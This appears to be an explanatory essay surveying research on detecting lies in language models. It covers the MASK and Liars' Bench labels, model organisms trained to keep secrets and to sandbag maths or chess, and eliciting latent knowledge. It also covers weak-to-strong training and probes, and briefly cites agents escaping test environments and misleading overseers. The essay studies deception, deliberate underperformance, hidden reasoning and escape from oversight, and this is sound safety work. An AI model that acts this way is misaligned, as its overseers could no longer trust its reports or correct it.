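It is often easy to check that an answer is false, but a false answer is not always a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that somebody accepts it as true. A model that names the wrong capital city may simply have the wrong belief. Researchers cannot observe belief or intention, so they have to infer them from what the model writes, its training or its internal activity.

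### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in November 2025 that nobody yet had the examples needed to test a detector of planned deception. They gave three reasons why a label of "lie" or "deception" might be wrong.

A false signal may involve no plan to deceive, as when a stick insect fools its predators. Language models may do something similar when they deny abilities that they show in other conversations. Their developers trained them to refuse certain requests, and the training may have attached a denial to that kind of question. Or the model may represent the denial as false and still produce it. The words are the same in both cases, but a detector that recognises a trained reflex could still miss a lie that a model produces by reasoning.

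The model may also be playing a role. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, puts models in situations where the truth is inconvenient. In one, the model works at a secure facility that has had an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described its own straight back and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie, but the answer reads like fiction, and the model may have no more intent to deceive than an actor speaking lines on stage.

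Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of MASK's situations unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer. But the question itself hints that a prompt may be a test, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not have treated it as one when responding to the original prompt.

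Finally, a prompt can change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen. It usually kept saying so when told to stop role-playing, but the same request almost always ended a role from MASK. The researchers conclude that the instruction had changed Gemini's belief about itself, so Gemini wasn't lying.

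Obedience is another possible explanation. Smith and colleagues doubt it because Gemini readily gave up the Qwen identity when the instruction said "Pretend you are Qwen". But a model told that it *is* Qwen, rather than told to pretend, has no role-play to stop, so it might obey both instructions by continuing to call itself Qwen.

### Possible workarounds

Smith and colleagues also assess five ways round these problems. They consider many of them valuable but none sufficient.

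| Workaround | Why it might help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements that the model believes to be false, and ignore intention | Such statements are easier to produce than planned deception | Researchers still have to establish belief, and reflexes, roles and changed beliefs raise the same doubts |
| Take the label from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Deception that the model doesn't write about gets the label "honest" |
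| Train a model to hold a chosen belief or to lie | The researchers choose what the model should believe | They still have to check that it does, which is harder if it has also learned to hide the belief |
| Study models that carry out realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | Each case has more possible explanations |
| Train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on planned ones | It may well work | Nobody can test whether it does |

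Realistic cases have become less scarce since 2025. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) cites incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. The agents were "seemingly aware" that their overseers would object. The word "seemingly" is needed because the label still depends on inferring what the agents knew.

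In practice, researchers have mostly ignored intention and tried to label statements that the model believes to be false.

### How MASK and Liars' Bench assign their labels

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A prompt pressures the model to give a false answer. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes/no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model judges what each reply implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do any replies from a model without a consistent belief.

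Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. A detector that matched the manual labels perfectly would therefore appear to be right on only about 86% of those examples when scored against the automatic labels. This check covers how the judge read the replies, but not whether the neutral answers revealed a belief. The researchers also did not check intention, which they say is built into the situations.

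In another check, GPT-4o was asked afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied. Its non-evasive answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This gives the labels some support, but a model can recognise a statement as false on rereading it even if it did not have the falsehood in mind when it made the statement.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that in one of MASK's six kinds of situation, the prompt supplies the facts, so the researchers ask no neutral questions. The label then depends on the assumption that the model believed its instructions, which is doubtful in cases like the President's visit.

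MASK can also miss lies. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a visitor asks whether the staff of a church know of any rodents there. The model says yes, but invents a pest-control company and claims that the animals are nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK labels the response "honest" because the proposition is only about whether the staff know.

These errors matter less for comparing models, MASK's main purpose, than for testing a detector on individual replies. But some comparisons depend on the labelling rules too. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples labelled as lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but to score lower on honesty (rank correlation about −0.6).

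The rule about consistent beliefs could produce part of that correlation. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50% of the propositions and a large one about 90%, and each contradicts its beliefs half the time. MASK would record lies on 25% of the examples for the small model and 45% for the large one, although they are equally honest about what they believe. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency check more often. In another analysis, they count only propositions on which a model has a consistent belief, which makes the comparison fairer.

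Liars' Bench, a dataset that Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, covers several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes four of its settings. In the simplest, the model is told to deceive, and it lies if it gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. In two others, the user states a harmful purpose, and the model lies if it denies knowing the answer or chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the fourth, the "convincing game", the model lies if it contradicts its established description of itself.

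These rules depend on the model's belief staying the same when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues questioned this assumption with a Qwen experiment modelled on the convincing game. They also tried a prompt in which the user claims that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. The rule would count this as a lie, but a model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal what it was doing.

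Cooney and colleagues report that the detectors tested on Liars' Bench did little better than guessing in many settings. Such a result can mean the detectors are poor, the labels are wrong, or both.

### A detector trained on 12 kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. Then they asked again under pressure. In a chess setting, for example, they told the model it would be shut down and deleted if its rating rose above 1,200. A model that had found the winning move under normal instructions now chose a worse one, and repeated it when asked to reconsider.

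A contradiction marked an answer only as a candidate lie. Another model, GPT-5, then reviewed the candidates using the correct answers and other background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be the model's own, 46% changed.

One cause was that models sometimes change their answers at random. A hint about the user's opinion can shift an answer towards that opinion or away from it, but the original labels counted every shift towards it as sycophancy, meaning that the model had said what the user wanted to hear. Some of the answers labelled as lies had therefore probably changed by chance.

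GPT-5's labels are better but still uncertain. The researchers chose it as judge because it agreed most often with one member of their team, on 53 of 65 examples (about 82%) according to their table. There were only five or ten examples for each kind of lie, and none for self-sycophancy. The judge's instructions also conflict, because they forbid it to infer intention but define an omission as "deliberately" leaving out important information.

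Hopkins and colleagues used these labels to train models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer whether they had just lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. They measured lie detection by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used for the X-ray models. It rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking a model without this training.

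Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. A detector trained on a model's denials of one ability did work when the model deliberately played chess badly, where it also claims to be less able than it is. But a detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why models misreport the reasons for their answers. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led models to choose it, and they then gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the star. If the process that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't hiding anything, and training on the label won't teach it to report that influence.

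The other two explanations concern the labels. Some statements labelled as lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model follows the user's wording, so the detector learns to spot agreement. In other cases, the context may have changed what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesman may hold different beliefs in that role, and a detector trained to label its statements as lies learns to spot the change of role.

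Hopkins and colleagues support the first explanation by pointing out that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. But GPT-5 had also assigned the labels by reading conversations from outside, so a model asked about "the AI in this conversation" may agree with the labels partly because it is doing the same task. The results can't separate the three explanations, and the detectors might have learned surface features even from perfect labels, as the pneumothorax models learned to detect chest drains.

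### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also train a model to have a secret and deny it. They call this a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe this or learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

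They therefore trained 13 models of their own and tested whether each model's secret affected its other behaviour. One kind was trained to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's sex. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. In tests unlike their training, models with a secret about the user's sex acted on it 78% of the time in the newer version and 60% in the older one. This behaviour is better evidence than the denial alone, because a memorised denial would not affect French grammar.

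The researchers then compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models.

Cooney and colleagues admit that this method is circular. Before a lie enters the test set, someone has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The set will therefore contain only lies that some method can detect, so detectors may perform better on it than they would against a model that hides its beliefs well.

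Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on seven of the same kinds of trained model, plus one of their own. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. To avoid establishing each model's beliefs for the training data, they collected 163,016 conversations in which the text itself shows whether a statement is false, for instance because it contradicts an earlier search result. These labels stay the same whichever model the probe reads. On five of the eight trained models, the AUC was between 0.90 and nearly 1. The probes did about as well as a method that asked the models whether they had lied and compared how strongly they leaned towards admitting it.

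A probe's failure on such a test can be hard to interpret. The probe's AUC was only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue, partly based on another method of reading the model's internal activity, that the model may not believe it has this habit when someone merely asks about it. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the habit.

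The researchers may be right that the model didn't believe it was lying when the detector missed its denials. But they had kept only denials that looked like lies based on the model's written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had found that, on 94% of new maths questions, such models reasoned about underperforming. If researchers can explain a miss by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, they need evidence about belief that doesn't come from the detector, because otherwise no test could show that the detector had failed.

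### Labels from written reasoning

Much of that evidence about belief comes from what models write before they answer. Anyone who uses this text to label an answer assumes that the text reflects what produced the answer. Labelling the answer "honest" also means assuming that the model had no plan to deceive if it wrote none down.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and mentions 60 of them in its reasoning. The other 40 get the label "honest". A detector that finds only the 60 will get a perfect score and miss 40% of the lies.

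Cooney and colleagues introduced a related bias by using the models' reasoning to choose the lies. Their best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was another language model that read that reasoning. They had also trained their models on written reasoning, so the models may have learned to produce such text without using it to reach their answers. For this reason, they tested the French translations and other new situations.

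Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most sophisticated known deceptions by language models all relied on written reasoning. They added that researchers might not be able to recognise deception without that reasoning.

Relying on models' written reasoning has since become riskier. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in spring 2026 about training that accidentally put pressure on this reasoning. This can happen if training scores the reasoning as well as the answer. A model may then learn to leave out thoughts that would lower its score, while still behaving the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite evidence that models can do more and more without written reasoning, so a future model may be able to plan a lie without writing any of it down.

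### Reasons to expect progress

A researcher who worked on Liars' Bench agreed that these difficulties were real and had slowed progress, but still expected lie detection to work. The researcher argued that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements, and that a detector of statements the model believes to be false would be useful whatever the model's intention. The Liars' Bench team first got this definition wrong, then corrected it after criticism from Google DeepMind.

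This seems right for ordinary facts. If a model names the same city as a country's capital in directions, quizzes and travel plans, and names another only under pressure, the answer it gives under pressure contradicts what can reasonably be called a belief. The strong hope needs more than this, because it concerns the model's beliefs about its own goals. There are fewer neutral questions about those, and the model may have been trained to answer all of them falsely.

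A definition can settle whether false statements made in role-play are lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. Under this definition, a model told to be a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. The paper's reason is that users see the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a character. That is a good reason to flag such claims, but a test built on this definition can't show whether a detector recognises an attempt to deceive.

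Many of the eight earlier probes tested failed on a set of 8,916 answers from ordinary assistants and from characters such as astrologers and medieval physicians. In a further test, the instructions ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so the wrong answer, [11], follows the instructions while the right one, (13), does not. Every probe failed at least one of three tests of this kind, and many tracked things like obedience or likely wording instead of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that probes which worked across five types of truth did poorly on flattering lies and when the user expected a false answer.

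Smith and colleagues suggest using games to avoid having to label each statement. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolves and try to avoid discovery, so lying helps them win. Suppose two equally good players each win half of their games. If one of them gets a lie detector and then wins 560 games out of 1,000, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which sentences were lies.

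The extra wins would show that the detector helps, but not necessarily that it detects lies. Werewolves have more reason to lie than other players, so the detector might instead recognise who is a werewolf. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing it on different games or variations of the rules. Cooney and colleagues favour a contest in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them. The first team could train its models to evade the detectors, but would still have to prove that the models were lying.

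## When the model can know what its labeller cannot

A model rewarded in training for answers that people judged correct may learn to give whatever answer people would judge correct, even when it has better information than they do. It can then mislead people without any plan to deceive them, even if every label in its training data was right.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows. In its example, the AI system that guards the diamond in the vault contains a predictor, which takes the camera's images so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera also produces a good video.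 To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations.

The developers could therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter learns from labelled answers, and people can only label situations they understand. To get such situations, the developers might let a weaker AI system run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious. They would have to hope that the reporter also answers honestly about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

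Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that fit these labels equally well. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. It is more generally called an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. In the easy situations people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a plan makes the video misleading, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator that it is safe.

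Chest drains caused the same difficulty, but a hospital can collect X-rays that show a collapsed lung without a drain. In the vault, the two reporters would give different answers only in situations where people can't tell what happened, so nobody can label those situations.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal meant to work without those labels. It uses a pair of worlds, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The video is identical in both, so the simulator gives the same answers. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is happening in the world. This would count against the simulator, but a reporter can give different answers in the two worlds without giving the right ones.

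### A reviewer who misses some bugs

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Its developers also want it to judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to detect.

Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code for training. Later the model reviews 1,000 pieces with subtle bugs, all of which the engineer would pass. An honest model that can find the bugs marks all 1,000 "incorrect", while an evaluation simulator marks them "correct". Whether training can distinguish these models depends on the engineer's mistakes:

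| Engineer's mistakes in training | Labels that the honest model matches | Labels that the simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses one recognisable kind of bug, which occurs in 200 pieces | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Slips on 200 pieces at random | About 9,800 | About 9,800 |

When the engineer always misses the same kind of bug, training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent here is any system that gives answers, and it is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward however circumstances change. The honest model isn't robustly capable because it loses reward on the 200 pieces. Random mistakes don't have this effect, since even the simulator can't predict them.

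Their other main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training procedure doesn't favour any robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this.

Correct labels favour honesty wherever there are labels, but they don't determine how an agent behaves where there are none. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the agent considers most likely to be true. They imagine a football referee who relies on linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. When a linesman is wrong, the referee makes an honest mistake. If the referee is later rewarded for every call that an infallible video check shows to be correct, the best strategy is still to report the most likely answer.

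### What the proof leaves open

The theorems prove less than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. According to the abstract, no training strategy that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But the proof also assumes that training is indifferent between solutions that match the labels equally well, which doesn't follow from using only feedback on behaviour. Ordinary training may strongly favour one such solution over another. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that networks tend to fit simpler functions first. If honest answering is simpler than simulating an evaluator, training might produce an honest model every time.

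Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would learn to answer from its own understanding of the situation, because it already needs that understanding to make predictions and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. But models that learn from human writing also pick up a great deal about what people believe, so simulating a person may be easy for them too. Training probably favours one of these two solutions, but it isn't clear which.

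Developers could also base feedback on the model's internal activity instead of its behaviour, rewarding the model for reporting what they find there. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. The theorems don't cover such methods, but anyone who builds a tool for reading a model's beliefs has to test it on beliefs they already know the model holds, which raises the same difficulties as labelled lies.

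The remaining premise is that the model and its developers share concepts and that each question has one clear meaning. This premise makes the developers' task easier, so dropping it would not help them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes learning to map the AI's model of the world onto a human's as the core difficulty. If ontology mismatch leaves nothing to map, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

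The theorem about learnable mistakes also describes an ideally trained agent. A real model trains on limited data for a limited time and may never learn the engineer's blind spot. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far real models copy their labellers' mistakes.

### Learning from a weaker labeller

Researchers can't easily run that experiment with people who know less than the model, because the results would be hard to score. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the person with a small language model. They first trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then took a much larger model, already trained on a great deal of text, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the true labels to measure how well it could do, a result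 called the ceiling.

Their measure is the share of the gap recovered:

(student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A share of 0% means the student is no better than its labeller. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the weak model scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the share by 50 points.

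Calculating the ceiling requires true labels, a serious limitation for a method meant for tasks where nobody has them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also checked their results against true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three steps and the same ratio, so it still relies on true labels.

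The results, with models up to the level of GPT-4, varied greatly by task:

| Task | Share recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak labellers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest labellers, over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of ever larger models, each on the last one's labels |
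| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on related text without labels |

Rewarding confidence means adding a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest labeller and the strongest student, this raised the typical share on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term should help when the student's predictions are better than the labels, but it made some results worse.

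The results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, which is also the task closest to how companies train chatbots, because developers use such predictions as the reward. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements alone would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

Students often agreed with their labeller on noticeably more examples than the labeller got right. If a labeller is right on 60% of examples, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 60%. If a student agrees on 75%, the two must have made the same mistake on at least 15%. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, which seems to contradict the ImageNet results, where larger models had apparently learned more of the labelling errors. The difference may be that the language models had learned from a great deal of other text before a short period of fine-tuning,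 so they probably already had concepts close to the target.

Longer training could undo the benefit. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the share recovered, but finding that moment requires true labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on the weak labels should lead the student to imitate its labeller perfectly, which would reduce the share recovered to zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that the student should avoid training too long. This fits the theorem about learnable mistakes, since the student does better than its labeller partly because it hasn't fully learned the labeller's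 mistakes.

The real problem could be harder than the one in these experiments, for two reasons. A future model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, whereas a large language model is unlikely to have learned how a smaller one errs, so imitating the labeller could become much easier. The students' training data also included text by people who were good at the tasks, but no such text exists for abilities beyond those of any human.

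The size of the gap also affects how much of it the student recovers, but not in the same way on every task. In an image-recognition test in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the share recovered fell steadily as the labeller got further behind the student's ceiling. On the language questions, larger students recovered more.

### Which weak labeller to trust

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that when a developer has several weak labellers, such as small models, simple programs and human experts, trusting the most accurate one can be a mistake, because a student model copies only the errors that it can represent. In one of the paper's examples, the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

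They also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which labeller is better for the student. Their proof uses three fair coins, u, z and v, each of which comes up +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Labeller 1 gives the answer 2u + z + v, and labeller 2 gives −2u + z − v. A student of labeller 1 learns 2u + z, and a student of labeller 2 learns −2u + z. The true value is u/2 + v in world A and the negative of that in world B. The average squared errors are then:

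| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of labeller 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Labeller 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of labeller 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The coins and the labellers' answers follow the same pattern in both worlds, so a developer without true labels can't know which labeller to use. The developer also can't tell whether training helps, because the student of labeller 1 is worse than its labeller in world A and better in world B. Training more students on the same answers wouldn't show the developer which world they are in, since those students also come out the same in both.

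In this example, a single accurate label would be enough to tell the two worlds apart, because when all three coins come up +1, the true value is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B. More generally, Li and Cai find that the number of true labels needed to choose between labellers depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The Dawid-Skene algorithm needs no true labels because it assumes independent errors. Here, a version of that assumption reduces the missing information to a single number, which it does not determine.

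The theorems cover only squared error and linear learners, so they don't apply to the usual fine-tuning of language models. The main obstacle doesn't depend on that restriction, because one can always imagine a different truth that leaves every labeller's answers unchanged. But the estimate of how many true labels would be enough may not carry over to language models.

### Labels and rewards that a model makes itself

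Some researchers leave out the weak labeller and have the model label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that the model finds coherent. They score a set by

U = α · P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Two different answers to the same maths problem contradict each other if both have the label "correct". Without I, the search could do well by giving every example the same label. It starts with a few random labels, often eight, and then adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

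Models fine-tuned on these labels were as accurate as models trained on true labels in two tests, one on maths solutions and one on common misconceptions. In another test, the model picked which of two blog posts a man had written and was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers could check the answers because the blog authors had stated their gender, as with the retina model.

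The misconceptions result is the most interesting for the vault, because an evaluation simulator would reproduce them. Labels that record popular beliefs can also be coherent, but the search seems to have found the true answers instead. That is encouraging, although the benchmark dates from 2021 and the model may have seen its answers during its original training.

Wen and colleagues also show where the method fails. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. The method can only find a concept that the model already associates with the question, so it doesn't work when the developers mean a different one.

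The same idea can supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested this with Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They corrupted the answer key by replacing some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Training still worked well for most combinations of model and subject when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% wrong. Once half the answers were wrong, however, results got worse for Qwen models on graph puzzles and for Llama models on maths and science.

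A model can learn from an answer key that is mostly wrong, and Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. They removed any problem that a model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, so each model could already solve every remaining problem some of the time. Training may mainly have made the models use methods they already had, which would explain why the answers mattered so little.

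They then replaced the answer key altogether. In one version, the model got a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training improved. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 training steps, as it converged on a single answer. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with its own majority, so it gets the full reward whether or not the answer is right. In another version, they rewarded the model's certainty, which led to collapse in every setting.

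A small Llama model could learn under these conditions after the researchers trained it on some 52 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text and then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. It then improved when it had only eight training problems, when 70% of the answers were wrong, or when its rewards came from its own majority votes. Training it on the final solutions without the reasoning was not enough.

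But these experiments still relied on true labels. The researchers kept only worked solutions whose final answers were correct, and they needed the correct answers to select problems of suitable difficulty. A developer could not take either step with problems that have no known answers.

### Searching for beliefs without labels

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns, Ye and colleagues, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes/no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". A probe reads the model's activity for each statement and gives the probability that it is true, which we can write as p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make the average of

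(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible. The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises indecision. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. No labels are needed, but a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss, so someone still has to work out which answer means "true". The Dawid-Skene algorithm has a similar ambiguity.

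In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that other properties besides truth also behave this way. For example, what most people believe is usually consistent too. For the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", a probe that tracks the truth gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1. If most people think the capital is Sydney, a probe that tracks popular belief gives 1 and 0 instead. Both probes have zero loss, so the method could find the evaluation simulator's answers as easily as the model's own beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that existing probes failed to generalise in very basic ways.

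*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the problem depends on which difference between the paired statements is most prominent. The most obvious difference is that one statement contains "Yes" and the other "No". The method removes this difference before training the probe, but research from 2023 had shown that the next most prominent one may not be the model's knowledge either. If each question came with a critic's opinion, for instance, the probe might learn to recognise which statement agrees with the critic. The poems about the sun show the same weakness, but there the concept the researchers wanted wasn't prominent at all.

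It is also unclear what would count as finding a belief. As Friedl and colleagues explain, some philosophers think beliefs are internal representations, while others think they are patterns of behaviour. On the first view, a probe could in principle read a belief directly. On the second, a researcher would also have to show that the model acts on what the probe found. The models with secrets about their users acted on those secrets when they chose feminine forms in French.

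### Research that is hard to judge

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, such as maths problems or chess puzzles. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a task without known answers. AI companies may want AI systems to do much of the research on whether the next system is safe. Someone then has to judge, for example, whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. The paper argues that people make systematic mistakes on such questions, so their approval isn't a reliable label.

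Training on reviewers' approval could make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI system produces 100 flawed experiments, 80 with ordinary errors and 20 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 26 flawed experiments that pass, 18 have subtle errors. Training that rewards whatever passes would push the system towards mistakes that reviewers miss.

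Developers could train the system on an easier task instead and hope that its skill carries over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests when they want it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that the easier task only teaches the system how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty well, getting better at predicting their results may not help. Nobody can check directly whether the skill carried over, because that would require judging the harder task.

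This is an argument, not an experimental result, and some skills may well carry over. The paper suggests ways to test this, such as tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or finished research too recent to be in the model's training data. Both would give researchers true labels, but only for problems that somebody has already solved.

Harris and colleagues propose to use the evaluators' known weaknesses. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example and, when the model is in use, tell it that an ideal evaluator will judge its answer. They hope the model learns how answers vary with the quality of the evaluation and can then answer for a better evaluator than any it trained with.

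One experiment trained a Llama model entirely on politically slanted text, with a label for the slant of each response. When the label was then set to "unbiased", the model's answers were even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. But the original model, which refused to answer more often, had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only about half of the drop. One related model from the same company wrote the training text and another judged the results, which could have favoured the method.

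The other experiment tested sycophancy by asking a Qwen model whether a user had solved an addition problem correctly. The labels described how easily the evaluator would accept a wrong answer. When the researchers described a strict evaluator, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely across the nine training runs, and three failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

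Neither experiment tests the hardest part of the problem. The slanted text came from both sides, so an unbiased answer lay between examples the model had seen. In the addition problems, the model earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on the evaluator. Rejecting it therefore already earned more points with every evaluator that gave less than 1 point for accepting it. In the vault, by contrast, no evaluator in the training data could reward the reporter for revealing a theft that none could detect.
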